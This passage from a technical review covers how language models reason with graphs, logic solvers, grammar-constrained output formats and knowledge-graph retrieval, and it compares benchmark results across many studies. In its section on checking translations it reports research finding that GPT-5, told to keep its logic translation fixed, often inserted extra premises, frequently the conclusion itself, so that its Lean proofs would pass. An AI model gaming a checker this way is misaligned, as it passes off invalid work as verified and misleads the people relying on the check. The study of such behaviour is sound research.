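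Average accuracy over five benchmarks rose from 43.3% to 61.0%. The gains were largest on AIW, a set of 200 short puzzles like the one about Alice (19.5% to 57.5%), and on the maths benchmark MathQA (38.1% to 67.2%). The trained model answered only one more question correctly on AR-LSAT, a set of 230 puzzles from a law school admission test that require the strictest deduction.

It is hard to attribute these gains to the graph format. The baseline prompt asked the original Llama only for an answer, while the trained model reasoned first and had learned from thousands of explanations by GPT-4o. The comparison lacks the obvious control, the same Llama fine-tuned on ordinary chains of thought for the same questions. Chen and colleagues did ask GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku for chains of thought on AIW, which raised their accuracy by 1.7 and 5.5 points, but these were different models without the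 extra training. The researchers also say their method improves "reasoning consistency", but they measured only accuracy.

The same training did not improve the average score of an 8-billion-parameter Llama (33.2% before, 32.9% after), perhaps partly because forcing a format on a small model itself hurts performance. Further reinforcement learning raised the average to 36.5%, but the model then began to leave out intermediate steps. Qwen3-8B in its thinking mode, which writes ordinary text, outscored the graph-trained 70-billion-parameter model on LogiQA, though Qwen3-8B's training data may have included the benchmark.

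Liu, Ou and colleagues (2026) ran better controls in *Graph Reasoning Paradigm*. In their format, each step is a node with a number, a list of the earlier nodes it depends on (its parents), and text. The model also gives each step one of seven labels: known, generate, aggregate, refine, reflect, reverse or associate. A "known" node restates the problem and has no parents, while an "aggregate" node must have at least two.

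The training data came from about 40,300 maths problems and 12,000 coding tasks. A larger model, Qwen3-Max-Preview, solved each problem in ordinary text, and a program checked the answer. Qwen3-Max then rewrote the correct solutions as graphs, checked that each node matched its label and was coherent with its parent nodes, and revised those that failed. The researchers fine-tuned two small Qwen models on the graphs and on some of the text solutions that Qwen3-Max had failed to convert.

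They followed this with reinforcement learning, using rewards that a program can compute from the graph's shape. (Other methods reward paths that exist in a knowledge graph, but here the only graph is the model's own.) If $V$ is the set of nodes and $n$ the number of disconnected pieces, three of the five rewards are

$$R_{conn}=\frac{1}{n}\qquad R_{reach}=\mathbb{1}[\text{start}\leadsto\text{answer}]\qquad R_{rev}=\frac{1}{|V|}\sum_{v\in V}\mathbb{1}[v\leadsto\text{answer}]$$

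where $\leadsto$ means that a directed path exists. The fourth is the share of the text that lies on a route from the start to the answer, and the fifth checks that the labels follow the rules. The total is a weighted average of all five.

Suppose a shop sold 17 apples on Monday and 25 on Tuesday, and the question is how many it sold in all. Nodes 1 and 2 contain the two numbers, node 3 adds them to get 42, node 4 is the observation that 42 is even, and node 5, which follows from node 3, gives the answer 42. The graph is connected and reaches the answer, so $R_{conn}$ and $R_{reach}$ are both 1. Node 4 is a dead end, so $R_{rev}$ is 4/5. Now suppose node 3 gives the total as 43 and node 5 still gives the answer 42. The response contradicts itself, but these three rewards and the reward for a correct answer stay the same.

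The method does prevent a neat graph from making up for a wrong answer. GRPO, the standard algorithm that it modifies, samples several responses to each question and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. Let $\bar r_{acc}$ be the share of correct responses in the group, $r$ a response's graph reward, and $\bar r^{+}$ and $\bar r^{-}$ the average graph rewards of the correct and the wrong responses. The training signal is then

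$$A=\begin{cases}(1-\bar r_{acc})+\max(0,\,r-\bar r^{+}) & \text{if the answer is correct}\\ -\bar r_{acc}+\min(0,\,r-\bar r^{-}) & \text{if it is wrong}\end{cases}$$

If three of four responses are correct, each correct one starts at 0.25 and its graph can only raise that value, while the wrong one starts at −0.75 and its graph can only lower it.

The table gives accuracy for the 8-billion-parameter model on three maths benchmarks, of which AMC23 and AIME24 come from competitions.

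| Training | MATH-500 | AMC23 | AIME24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 60.1% | 38.1% | 10.0% |
| Fine-tuning on ordinary chains of thought | 76.5% | 67.8% | 31.5% |
| Fine-tuning on graphs | 81.6% | 75.0% | 40.0% |
| Reinforcement learning, standard GRPO | 88.8% | 79.9% | 43.8% |
| Reinforcement learning, full graph method | 91.2% | 82.5% | 46.7% |
| Full graph method without the protection for accuracy | 84.2% | 76.2% | 32.5% |

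Most of the improvement comes from training that doesn't need a graph. On AIME24, fine-tuning on ordinary chains of thought gained 21.5 points, and fine-tuning on graphs instead gained a further 8.5. The graph rewards then added 2.9 points over standard GRPO. AIME24 has only 30 problems, so 8.5 points is two or three problems, although the graph format also scored higher on the larger MATH-500. The ordinary chains of thought covered the same problems as the graphs, but Qwen3-Max had also edited and checked the graphs, so cleaner explanations may account for some of the difference.

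The last row suggests that rewarding structure alone can hurt accuracy. Without the protection for accuracy, the model did worse on AIME24 than it had after fine-tuning alone. The graph was more clearly useful for controlling length. The rewards for connectedness and for staying on the route to the answer cut the average response on AIME24 by about two-thirds, and accuracy rose slightly. Liu, Ou and colleagues did not measure whether the steps were any more valid.

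### Leaving the deduction to a solver

Logic-LM and LINC, two systems from 2023, have a language model translate the premises and the question into formulas. A solver then derives conclusions from the formulas by fixed rules. Cheng and colleagues explain that LINC uses first-order logic, while Logic-LM uses one of four formal languages depending on the problem. If the solver can't run the formulas, Logic-LM sends the error message back to the model, which tries again.

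First-order logic has symbols for "for every $x$" ($\forall x$), "there is at least one $x$" ($\exists x$), "and" ($\land$), "if … then" ($\to$) and "not" ($\neg$). In a small example, the premises are that some cities in France have a metro and that Annecy is a city in France, and the question is whether Annecy has a metro. We write $C(x)$ for "$x$ is a city in France", $M(x)$ for "$x$ has a metro" and $a$ for Annecy.

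| | Correct translation | With a quantifier error |
|---|---|---|
| Some cities in France have a metro | $\exists x\,(C(x)\land M(x))$ | $\forall x\,(C(x)\to M(x))$ |
| Annecy is a city in France | $C(a)$ | $C(a)$ |
| Query: Annecy has a metro | $M(a)$ | $M(a)$ |
| Solver's result | unknown | true |

With the correct translation, the solver can prove neither $M(a)$ nor $\neg M(a)$, because the premises hold when Lyon has a metro, whether or not Annecy has one.

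With the quantifier error, the first formula means that every city in France has a metro. The solver substitutes Annecy for $x$ to get $C(a)\to M(a)$, combines this with $C(a)$, and derives $M(a)$. Both steps are valid, but Annecy has no metro, and the original sentences don't entail that it does. Error messages can't reveal the mistake because the wrong formula is well formed.

Other errors can keep a solver from reaching a valid conclusion. *Instruct, Not Answer* (2026) describes models that omit the $\forall$ or write "like" in one formula and "likes" in another, which a solver treats as unrelated predicates.

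A solver can also prevent contradictions between answers. A sound solver will never prove both a statement and its negation from one consistent set of formulas, however many questions a user asks. This guarantee no longer holds if the model translates the text again for each question, because the translations may differ.

*SymbolLKG* (Fan, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) turns the text into a graph before using a logic solver. A language model extracts four kinds of node: entities, concepts, rules and constraints. For instance, "If A then B" becomes a rule node, and "GPA above 3.8" becomes a constraint. The system finds the nodes most relevant to the question, adds rules and constraints within a few hops, and removes any that the model judges unnecessary. A router then chooses among three solvers: Z3 for arithmetic and puzzles with many constraints, Prover9 for first-order logic, and Pyke for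 simple relational questions. The model writes the code for the chosen solver and gets up to three attempts to fix errors.

SymbolLKG averaged 78.7% over five logic benchmarks, compared with 74.5% for Logic-LM and 69.6% for chain of thought. It scored much higher than Logic-LM on AR-LSAT (57.9% against 43.0%) but lower on FOLIO (71.4% against 78.9%) and ProofWriter (73.6% against 79.7%), which test deduction from written rules. Fan and colleagues attribute Logic-LM's higher scores on those two benchmarks to its prompts, which were written for each dataset.

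The comparison is weak evidence that the graph helps. The Logic-LM and chain-of-thought scores match those the Logic-LM paper published for GPT-4 in 2023, while SymbolLKG ran on Llama-3.3-70B. Without a chain-of-thought score for the same Llama model, we can't tell how much the graph and the solvers contributed. SymbolLKG also took an average of two minutes per problem.

Whether a solver helps depends on the problem. *When Do Symbolic Solvers Enhance Reasoning in Large Language Models?* (He and Wang, 2025) compared GPT-4o's own reasoning with programs it wrote for a solver. Using a solver raised accuracy from 28.2% to 71.7% on logic-grid puzzles, which give explicit clues and are hard because there are many combinations to try. It lowered accuracy from 81.8% to 27.4% on EntailmentBank, which requires building an argument from everyday and scientific facts.

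The prompts explain part of that contrast. GPT-4o had a worked example in the successful puzzle test but none on EntailmentBank. Without an example, the same solver language, Prolog, barely helped on the puzzles either (28.9%). GPT-4o is also an old model now, and current models need less help with the puzzles.

But solvers may struggle with everyday arguments, because these leave premises out. Cheng and colleagues give the example of a rule that a person who reads a book gains knowledge, and a statement that Harry read *Walden*. A reader concludes that Harry gained knowledge, but a solver returns "uncertain" because it has no formula for "Harry is a person" or "*Walden* is a book".

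### Checking the translation

A model can supply such missing premises, but it can also add any assumption that would make the proof work. Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026), in *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, tested whether GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 do this. They gave the models 303 logic problems to translate and prove in Lean, a language whose checker accepts only valid proofs. When the models translated and proved a problem in one pass, 87% to 99% of their outputs passed the checker, and the researchers found no systematic cheating. The models usually reported failure when they couldn't find a proof.

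Splitting translation and proof into two stages made matters worse. GPT-5 was supposed to leave its translation unchanged while proving the result, but it added premises in 107 of 909 runs. In 59 of the 105 cases analysed, the added premise was the conclusion itself. Comparing the two stages reveals these additions. DeepSeek-R1 rarely altered its translation, and its errors came from mistranslating the premises initially, which such a comparison can't catch. In one single-pass run, it translated "a design by Max" as a design that Max adores and then proved a false conclusion true, and the judge, Claude Opus 4.5, missed the change.

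*FOL-Proof* (Clark and Katz, 2026) checks translations of sentences into logical formulas without using a language model to judge them. A hand-built grammar of English derives the possible readings of a sentence, and a solver compares the model's formula with each reading by searching for a situation in which the two differ in truth value. The formula passes if, for at least one reading, no such situation can exist. For example, "Every student read a book" may mean that they all read the same book or that each read some book, and FOL-Proof accepts a formula for either reading. It abstains if it can't fully analyse the sentence.

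The researchers planted single errors in correct translations, including swapped quantifiers like the one in the metro example. FOL-Proof caught all of the nearly 50,000 errors. The best language-model judge, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, caught 98% on the simple sentences of ProofWriter but 50% on longer ones.

When FOL-Proof sent a problem to the solver only if every sentence had passed, all of its answers were correct. But it answered only 25.5% of the questions on ProofWriter, 56.7% on PrOntoQA and 70.2% on RuleTaker. One failed sentence blocks the whole problem, so if each sentence had an independent 95% chance of passing, a problem with 20 sentences would reach the solver only 36% of the time. The translators were also small models, and stronger ones would probably get more formulas accepted.

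Repairing errors is harder than detecting them. Clark and Katz took 500 rejected translations and gave the model three attempts to fix each one. Asking it to try again fixed 4.8%, and telling it what kind of error it had made fixed 22.8%. Showing it the formulas that the grammar had derived raised this to 62.6%, but the model then had little to do except copy them.

The grammar also sometimes allowed readings that few people would intend, such as taking "some A is not P" to mean that no A is P. The check is meant to prevent this kind of quantifier error. The researchers had to write separate interpretation rules for each benchmark's conventions. The benchmark sentences are mostly short and regular, so the system would probably abstain more often on ordinary prose.

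## Does forcing a format damage reasoning?

Forcing a language model to answer in a fixed format can make it less accurate, mainly when the model is small or the format doesn't let it reason before answering. Much of the loss occurs even when users request the format in the prompt without enforcing it with software. Letting the model reason in ordinary text first usually recovers most of the lost accuracy.

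These studies most often use JSON, which puts values in named fields, as in {"currency": "euro"}. Developers want output in a fixed format because other programs have to read it. A logic solver, for example, rejects a formula with a missing bracket.

### How a grammar restricts the next token

A formal grammar is a set of rules that defines which strings are valid. A small one for the question about Ada might require the text `{"currency": "`, then a currency name, then `"}`, and allow only the names "euro", "franc" and "pound". Rules can refer to themselves, which allows nesting, such as brackets inside brackets.

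Grammar-constrained decoding enforces these rules while the model writes. *Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023) describes the procedure. At each step, a program called an incremental parser reads the text so far and works out which tokens could come next in some valid string. A mask sets the probability of every other token to zero, and the software rescales the remaining probabilities so that they sum to one, which is called renormalisation. Let $m(x_{1:t})$ be 1 if the text up to token $t$ is the beginning of some valid string, and 0 otherwise. The new probability of token $x_t$ is

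$$P_{\text{mask}}(x_t\mid x_{<t})=\frac{P(x_t\mid x_{<t})\;m(x_{1:t})}{\sum_{v}P(v\mid x_{<t})\;m(x_{<t},v)}$$

where the sum runs over every token $v$ in the vocabulary. Suppose the grammar requires a currency name next, and the model gives "euro" a probability of 0.6, "franc" 0.1 and "The" 0.3. The mask removes "The", and renormalisation raises "euro" to 0.86 and "franc" to 0.14. If the model always picks the likeliest token and its output would have been valid anyway, the mask changes nothing.

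A model's tokens don't line up with a grammar's symbols, which complicates masking. A single token may contain both a closing quotation mark and a closing brace, which the grammar treats separately. *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (2025) speeds up the process by working out in advance which tokens can stand for which sequences of symbols. The same masking can also confine a model to paths from a knowledge graph that are stored in a tree called a trie.

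The mask guarantees only the form of the output. In the example, {"currency": "pound"} is valid and wrong.

### How masking distorts the probabilities

Masking checks only whether a valid ending exists, not how likely the model is to write it. Suppose the first token is A with probability 0.9 or B with probability 0.1, and each has exactly one valid ending. Without masking, the model would write the valid ending only 1% of the time after A, but 90% of the time after B.

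Both tokens can lead to a valid string, so the mask allows both, and the model picks A 90% of the time. The mask then forces the valid ending, which the model would almost never have written, so the output is the A string 90% of the time.

Now suppose we let the model write freely and keep only the valid outputs. It writes a valid A string with probability 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009 and a valid B string with probability 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. Among valid outputs, the A string's share is

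$$\frac{0.009}{0.009+0.09}\approx 9\%$$

Park, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*, call this second distribution the right target. If $L$ is the set of valid strings, the probability of a whole output $x$ should be

$$Q(x)=\frac{P(x)\,\mathbb{1}[x\in L]}{\sum_{x'}P(x')\,\mathbb{1}[x'\in L]}$$

To sample from it one token at a time, the decoder would replace the mask $m$ with $c(x_{1:t})$, the probability that the model would produce a valid string if it continued without constraints. In the example, $c$ is 0.01 after A and 0.9 after B, while the mask is 1 for both.

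Park and colleagues illustrate the effect with a prompt for a string of 0s and 1s ending in 1. Mixtral, an open model, complied about 90% of the time. They then imposed a grammar that accepts only 00000 and any five-digit string starting with 1. Compliance fell to 30%, because whenever the model began with 0, it had to output 00000.

Letting the model write freely and discarding invalid outputs samples from $Q$ exactly, but it is slow. In the A and B example it would take about ten attempts per valid output, and *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) notes that there is no guarantee on how many attempts a grammar will need. Computing $c$ exactly is also intractable in general, because $c$ depends on every possible continuation.

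Park and colleagues' algorithm, ASAp, estimates $c$ from repeated samples. It starts with the ordinary mask and records how much probability the mask removed along each string it has sampled. If the endings in the example are one token long, ASAp needs only one string starting with A to find that 99% of the probability after A was invalid. It then lowers its estimate of $c$ after A from 1 to 0.01, and the chance of choosing A next time drops from 90% to about 8%. Once it has also sampled a string starting with B, that chance reaches the correct 9%. Longer outputs need many more samples.

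*GrammarRL* (2026) instead uses reinforcement learning to adapt the model to the grammar. This raised scores by an average of 9.8 points on three structured-generation tasks, without adding overhead when the model is used.

Correcting the distortion brings the output closer to what the model would have written, which helps only if the model assigns high probability to good outputs. How much the distortion reduces accuracy is a separate question.

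### The dispute over lost accuracy

*Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024) started the argument by reporting large losses on reasoning tasks. On the maths problems of GSM8K, asking for JSON with one field for the reasoning and another for the answer lowered Llama-3-8B's accuracy from 75.1% to 48.9% and Claude 3 Haiku's from 86.5% to 23.4%. Gemini 1.5 Flash lost almost nothing. Parsing errors, which affected 60% of Haiku's JSON responses on this benchmark, caused part of Haiku's drop.

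Another cause was the order of the fields. One task was to join the last letters of several names. In JSON mode, a setting meant to produce valid JSON, GPT-3.5 Turbo put the answer before the reasoning in every response on this task, so the reasoning came too late to help. But on classification tasks, where the model chooses from a fixed list, JSON mode often matched or beat ordinary text.

Kurt, in *Say What You Mean*, blamed the prompts. One of the JSON prompts told Llama that it "must use the tool" but described no tool and never mentioned JSON. Kurt reran three of the tasks on the same model with better prompts, and structured output scored higher than unstructured output on all three: 78% against 77% on GSM8K, 77% against 73% on last letters, and 44% against 41% on tracking shuffled objects. These margins are small (the four-point gap on last letters is six questions out of 150), and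 Kurt's employer, .txt, makes software for structured output. But the criticism of the prompts holds up. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Before Constraining*, found further mistakes in them, including an instruction to choose one of "four" options that was followed by a list of seven letters.

Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Impact of Structured Output Format on Large Language Models*, used matched prompts and statistical tests to look for a causal effect of format on GPT-4o's answers. They compared eight tasks in three formats and counted each of the 24 comparisons at two thresholds of statistical significance, which gave 48 scenarios. They found no causal effect in 43 of them. At the stricter threshold, two comparisons showed an effect. JSON lowered accuracy on the shuffled objects task from 99.2% to 96.5%, and YAML raised it on the last letters task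 from 94.0% to 97.7%. Chance alone would produce about one such result in 24 tests.

Still, failing to detect an effect doesn't show that there is none. On questions about running computer systems, accuracy was 25% in ordinary text and 33% in JSON, and this difference counted as no effect. The main experiments also only tested requests for a format, so they provide little evidence about masking.

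### Separating the prompt from the decoder

In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) measured separately how much performance drops when a prompt requests a format and how much more it drops when the decoder enforces one. To do this, they ran the same format-requesting prompt with and without a grammar constraining the output. They tested ten models on competition maths (MATH-500), graduate-level science questions (GPQA) and logic puzzles (ZebraLogic), in JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX. Six were open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, with 3 to 32 billion parameters, and four were available only through their developers' services.

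For the six open models, a prompt that showed the grammar and worked examples lowered accuracy by an average of 3.9 points compared with free text. Enforcing the grammar lowered it by another 1.6 points. Enforcement also raised the share of valid outputs from 55.7% to 92.2%, so invalid output doesn't explain the drop in accuracy.

The table shows each model's average accuracy in free text and the average change under the four formats, with the models' separate reasoning modes turned off. The figures are averages over several versions of the prompt, so they differ slightly from the 3.9 and 1.6.

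| Model | Free text | Format requested | Format enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 67.1% | −5.8 | −8.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.5% | −6.6 | −8.7 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 72.7% | −0.9 | −2.3 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 67.7% | −3.5 | −6.7 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 42.9% | −3.4 | −4.8 |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 56.2% | −4.9 | −4.3 |
| GPT-5-nano | 61.9% | −5.2 | −8.0 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 70.8% | +2.5 | −15.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 78.6% | +1.2 | +1.6 (JSON only) |
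| Grok 4.1 Fast | 72.9% | +2.5 | +4.3 (JSON only) |

The three newer closed models did no worse on average when the prompt only requested a format. Some improved, particularly on the logic puzzles, where a template seems to have made them work through the clues more carefully. But GPT-5.4-nano did much worse when a grammar enforced any format other than JSON. On MATH-500, its accuracy fell by 59 points in XML and 29 in LaTeX. It filled the answer field with placeholders such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints" instead of calculating. The older GPT-5-nano handled the same XML prompt well, and Lee and colleagues suspect that the newer model's training covered only JSON.

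In some cases, the decoder matters more than the averages suggest. On MATH-500, enforcing JSON lowered the scores of Qwen3-32B, Qwen3-8B and SmolLM3-3B by 6 to 11 points more than requesting it did. For two of these models, this roughly doubled the loss.

Scoring errors can also inflate these losses. Lee and colleagues first used a program to extract the answers on MATH-500, but it missed many correct ones inside the markup. Switching to a language-model judge cut the average measured loss on MATH-500 from 10.1 points to 6.6.

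The loss of accuracy from merely requesting a format may be related to response length. The structured response was shorter than the free one in 71% of cases, and the median reduction across all pairs was 162 tokens. Correct answers most often turned wrong where the length changed most, in either direction, both with and without a mask. Some of these changes may be random, because the researchers drew only one sample per question at a setting that allows variation.

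Two ways of putting the reasoning first recovered most of the loss. In the first, the model answers in free text, then rewrites the answer in the required format in a separate call. This was significantly more accurate than a single formatted response in 42 of 72 combinations of model, task and format, and less accurate in only two. The second turns on the model's reasoning mode, which produces a long chain of thought before the formatted answer. It improved 43 combinations and worsened 11, but it did not help with writing. Asking Qwen3-32B for LaTeX lowered the rated quality of its prose by 6.8 points without reasoning mode and 8.4 with it. Writing first and formatting afterwards cut the loss to 0.5 points.

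Other results suggest that how much of the effect comes from the prompt and how much from the decoder varies by model. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) found that requesting JSON changed accuracy by between −5.7 and +3.4 points across three models. Enforcing JSON during decoding then lowered accuracy by 1.2 points for Qwen3-8B but 25.3 for Llama-3.1-8B. Schall and de Melo (2025), in *The Hidden Cost of Structure*, found that constraints often help models without instruction training, while instruction-trained models frequently do worse on text-generation tasks. *Constrained Decoding* (2026) reports that masking consistently helps when the prompt, expected output and grammar all match, though reasoning inside JSON can still perform worse than reasoning in free text.

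Newer closed models can also lose accuracy. According to *Capacity, Not Format* (2026), JSON reduces accuracy only slightly when a task is well within a model's ability, and more when the task is near its limit. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored about 89% in every format on a task where the smaller Haiku lost 36 points. On the harder AIME maths competition, Claude Opus 4.7 fell from 96.2% to 91.0%.

### Free reasoning, constrained answers

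*CRANE* (Banerjee, Suresh et al., 2025) gives a theoretical argument for letting a model reason before it formats its answer. Theorists model a single pass through the network as a circuit with a constant number of layers, and they call the class of problems such circuits can solve TC⁰. If the grammar accepts only a one-token "yes" or "no", the model gets one pass, so it can solve only problems in TC⁰.

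One problem that probably lies outside this class is whether a directed graph of any size contains a route from one node to another, for instance from Ada to the euro. This is among the hardest problems in a class called NL, so a model limited to "yes" or "no" could solve it in general only if TC⁰ and NL were the same, which most theorists doubt. With room to write out its steps, a suitably built model can simulate any step-by-step computation. The remedy is to extend the original grammar $G$ with a rule that puts reasoning $R$ in front of the answer:

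$$G_a\rightarrow R\,G$$

The proof applies only when the set of permitted outputs is finite, so it doesn't cover a JSON format that begins with an unlimited text field for reasoning. It also concerns what is possible on ever larger inputs, so we can't use it to predict how many points a model will lose on short puzzles.

The CRANE decoder applies this idea. The model is prompted, with examples, to enclose formal expressions in double angle brackets. It writes freely until it produces the opening brackets, which switch on the mask. The closing brackets switch it off. The mask can switch on and off many times in one response.

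The researchers tested CRANE on nine models with GSM-Symbolic, a set of maths word problems in which variables replace the numbers, so the answer is a formula. They also tested it on three models with 203 problems from FOLIO, where the model translates text into first-order logic for a solver. The table shows some of the results.

| Benchmark | Model | Grammar throughout | Free chain of thought | CRANE |
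|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-Symbolic | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 29% | 29% | 38% |
| GSM-Symbolic | Llama-3.1-8B | 26% | 30% | 33% |
| GSM-Symbolic | QwQ-32B | 38% | 43% | 46% |
| FOLIO | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 28.1% | 18.7% | 31.0% |
| FOLIO | Llama-3.1-8B | 39.4% | 32.0% | 46.3% |

On GSM-Symbolic, CRANE beat an unconstrained chain of thought by 2 to 10 points. Omitting the chain of thought hurt performance there, while the grammar itself did little harm. Without a chain of thought, models constrained by the grammar did at least as well as unconstrained ones in eight of nine cases.

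On FOLIO, even applying the grammar to the whole output beat free text, partly because the grammar allowed reasoning in comments and partly because many free-text formulas were malformed. For Llama-3.1-8B, the solver could read 57% of the free-text outputs and 86% of CRANE's. Of the outputs it could read, 56% were correct with free text and 54% with CRANE, so CRANE's gain came mostly from producing more formulas that the solver could read. A grammar can't catch quantifier errors like the one in the metro example.

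Nguyen, Silva and colleagues use a simpler scheme that switches only once. The model reasons freely until it writes a trigger, such as an opening brace, and the mask then controls the rest of the output. With Llama-3-8B, the scheme scored 77.9% on GSM8K, compared with 74.7% when a second model extracted the answers from free text. However, a model may write a brace in the middle of a calculation and have to answer too early, which hurt the smallest models on GSM8K. Using only the end-of-text token as the trigger avoids this.

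Most of these studies score only the final answer, not the reasoning steps. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues illustrate their method with a puzzle that asks who Bob ends up with after five dancers swap partners. Llama's reasoning goes wrong at the second swap and finishes with both Bob and Claire dancing with Helga. Helga is still the correct answer, and the decoder outputs it as valid JSON, so neither a format check nor the accuracy score detects the contradiction.

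### Models under 3 billion parameters

Small models, which can run on a phone or laptop, have less capacity to handle formatting on top of a task. In *The Constraint Tax*, Ray (2026) tested three models with 0.5 to 1.7 billion parameters on simple synthetic tasks such as two-step arithmetic. When the prompt requested JSON without enforcing it, 61.5% of outputs were valid. Enforcing a JSON format that contained only the answer raised this to 100%, but accuracy fell from 19.7% to 11.0%, and the share of outputs that were valid but wrong rose from 49.5% to 88.9%.

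The loss was much smaller for software that can use only valid JSON. The share of answers that were both correct and usable fell only from 12.0% to 11.0%, because many of the correct answers under the prompt alone were in malformed output. One of the three models, SmolLM2, became more accurate under enforcement because it did so poorly without enforcement. A larger model with 3 billion parameters still fell from 39.0% to 23.7%.

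Ray's most striking result comes from 200 requests to schedule a meeting. Qwen2.5-1.5B got 91.5% of the meetings right when only the prompt asked for JSON, but 48.0% when software enforced the format. Its JSON was valid every time in both cases. Nearly all the errors were wrong durations, such as 180 minutes for a 30-minute meeting.

Masking in general does not easily explain this. If the model always picked the most likely token, a mask that removed only invalid outputs would not have changed answers that were already valid. The software may have imposed further constraints, such as a particular field order or spacing, or the sampling may have differed. Ray also found that SmolLM2's accuracy depended on which of two common programs enforced the format.

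Reasoning first also helped in a smaller test with four models. Enforcing an answer-only format gave 26.8% accuracy, and requesting JSON gave 31.5%. Letting the models solve the problem before putting the answer into JSON gave 40.7%, with every output valid.

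## How do retrieved or explored graph paths guide an answer?

A grammar controls only the form of an answer. To improve the content, a system can fetch facts from a knowledge graph and add them to the prompt. The model then answers questions about those facts correctly much more often. But the system may fetch the wrong facts, and even when it fetches the right ones, the model may not use them.

The methods differ in how they choose what to fetch. Reasoning on Graphs plans a sequence of relations before it looks at the graph. Think-on-Graph explores one hop at a time, and SubgraphRAG scores all the nearby triples at once. To compare them, take a real benchmark question: "What type of government is used in the country with Northern District?" The expected answer is a parliamentary system, and it takes two triples to get there (with the relation names simplified):

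- (Northern District, first-level division of, Israel)
- (Israel, form of government, parliamentary system)

### Planning the relations first

Luo, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning on Graphs*, fine-tuned Llama-2-7B to write plans. A plan is a sequence of relations with no entities in it, here "first-level division of, form of government". The system then works in three steps:

1. The model reads the question and writes its three likeliest plans.
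2. A program starts at Northern District, follows each plan through the graph and collects every path that matches.
3. The model reads the question and the paths, and writes an answer.

If $q$ is the question, $z$ a plan, $\mathcal{G}$ the graph and $a$ the answer, then

$$P(a\mid q,\mathcal{G})=\sum_{z}P(a\mid q,z,\mathcal{G})\,P(z\mid q)$$

The last factor doesn't contain $\mathcal{G}$, so the planner has no access to Northern District's edges and relies on what it learned about the graph in training. If all three plans began with "capital", the program would reach a city, find no form of government there, and return nothing.

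The model can also learn bad plans from its training data. For each training question, the researchers took the shortest paths in the graph between the question's entity and the answer, and used the relations along them as the correct plans. Such a path reaches the answer, but may do so by coincidence. Suppose a question asks for the currency used in Ada's birthplace, and Ada was born in Lyon and works in Turin. The path from Ada to her birthplace, its country and that country's currency reaches the euro in three hops, but so does the path that starts with her workplace. Training would treat both as correct plans for the question.

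The table shows the results of changing parts of the system. In the last row, a program returned every entity at the end of a retrieved path, without a model to choose among them.

| Version | WebQSP precision | WebQSP recall | WebQSP F1 | CWQ precision | CWQ recall | CWQ F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 74.8 | 75.8 | 70.8 | 57.7 | 58.2 | 56.2 |
| No paths in the prompt | 57.3 | 50.2 | 49.7 | 35.4 | 34.8 | 33.8 |
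| Random paths | 38.7 | 38.3 | 35.2 | 39.0 | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| All path endpoints, no answering model | 46.9 | 79.9 | 49.6 | 18.9 | 67.9 | 22.3 |

Planned paths added more than 20 points of F1 on both WebQSP and CWQ. On WebQSP, the model did much worse with random paths than with none, so irrelevant evidence can mislead it. The paper presents this as a general conclusion, but on CWQ the model did slightly better with random paths than with none.

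The answering model is good at discarding noise. On CWQ, it tripled precision compared with returning every path endpoint, but recall fell from 67.9 to 58.2 because it also discarded some correct answers. Retrieving paths for more plans covered more of the correct answers but barely changed the final F1, because the extra paths brought more noise.

The planner can also supply paths to a model that has had no such training. Giving ChatGPT these paths raised the share of WebQSP questions for which its first answer was correct (Hits@1) from 66.8% to 81.5%.

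### Exploring one hop at a time

*Think-on-Graph* (Sun, Xu and colleagues, 2023) describes a graph agent that gives the model the available edges before it chooses among them. The agent needs no training. For the Northern District question, a program first lists every relation attached to that entity, and the model selects the three that seem most useful. The program fetches the entities those relations lead to, and the model selects up to three of them. The model then evaluates whether the paths so far are enough to answer the question.

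After one round, the paths may include Israel but nothing about its government, so the model should continue searching. A second round can reach "parliamentary system". The search extends several partial paths at once and drops the weaker ones, a procedure called beam search. If the model still rates the evidence as insufficient after three rounds, it answers from what it learned in training.

Every path the program fetches is grounded, but the model can still miss the answer if it drops the wrong relation early. The first list might include a relation for the district's government officials, which sounds closer to a question about government than "first-level division of" does. If none of the relations it keeps leads to Israel, later rounds explore from the wrong places. Keeping several paths makes this less likely. When the researchers kept only the most plausible path, accuracy fell from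 76.2% to 46.1% on WebQSP and from 58.8% to 30.1% on CWQ.

The search can also continue past a correct answer. *FiDeLiS* (Sui, He and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a question about the form of government in the country that uses the Iranian rial. Think-on-Graph went from the rial to Iran and then to "Islamic republic", which is one of the correct answers. It then followed the relation back to Iran and answered "Iran".

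FiDeLiS rewrites the question as a statement and stops extending a path when the language model judges that the path entails the statement. Using this test, instead of asking the model whether the evidence is sufficient as Think-on-Graph does, raised accuracy on WebQSP from 74.1% to 79.3%. Paths averaged 2.4 hops, compared with 3.1 for Think-on-Graph and 2.3 for the reference paths. But a language model makes the judgement, so passing the test doesn't guarantee entailment.

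Despite these failures, exploring the graph helps a lot compared with using no graph. GPT-4 scored 67.3% on WebQSP with an ordinary chain of thought and 82.6% with Think-on-Graph. On CWQ it rose from 46.0% to either 67.6% or 69.5%. (The paper's tables disagree about which of these scores belongs to the main method and which to a cheaper variant.)

### Scoring all the nearby triples at once

SubgraphRAG, which Li, Miao and Li introduced in *Simple Is Effective* (2024), uses a small neural network to choose the evidence. The network scores each triple using numerical representations of the question and the triple, along with features that record how the triple's entities connect to the entity in the question. The system puts the highest-scoring triples, for example the top 100, in the prompt, and the language model answers from them in a single call.

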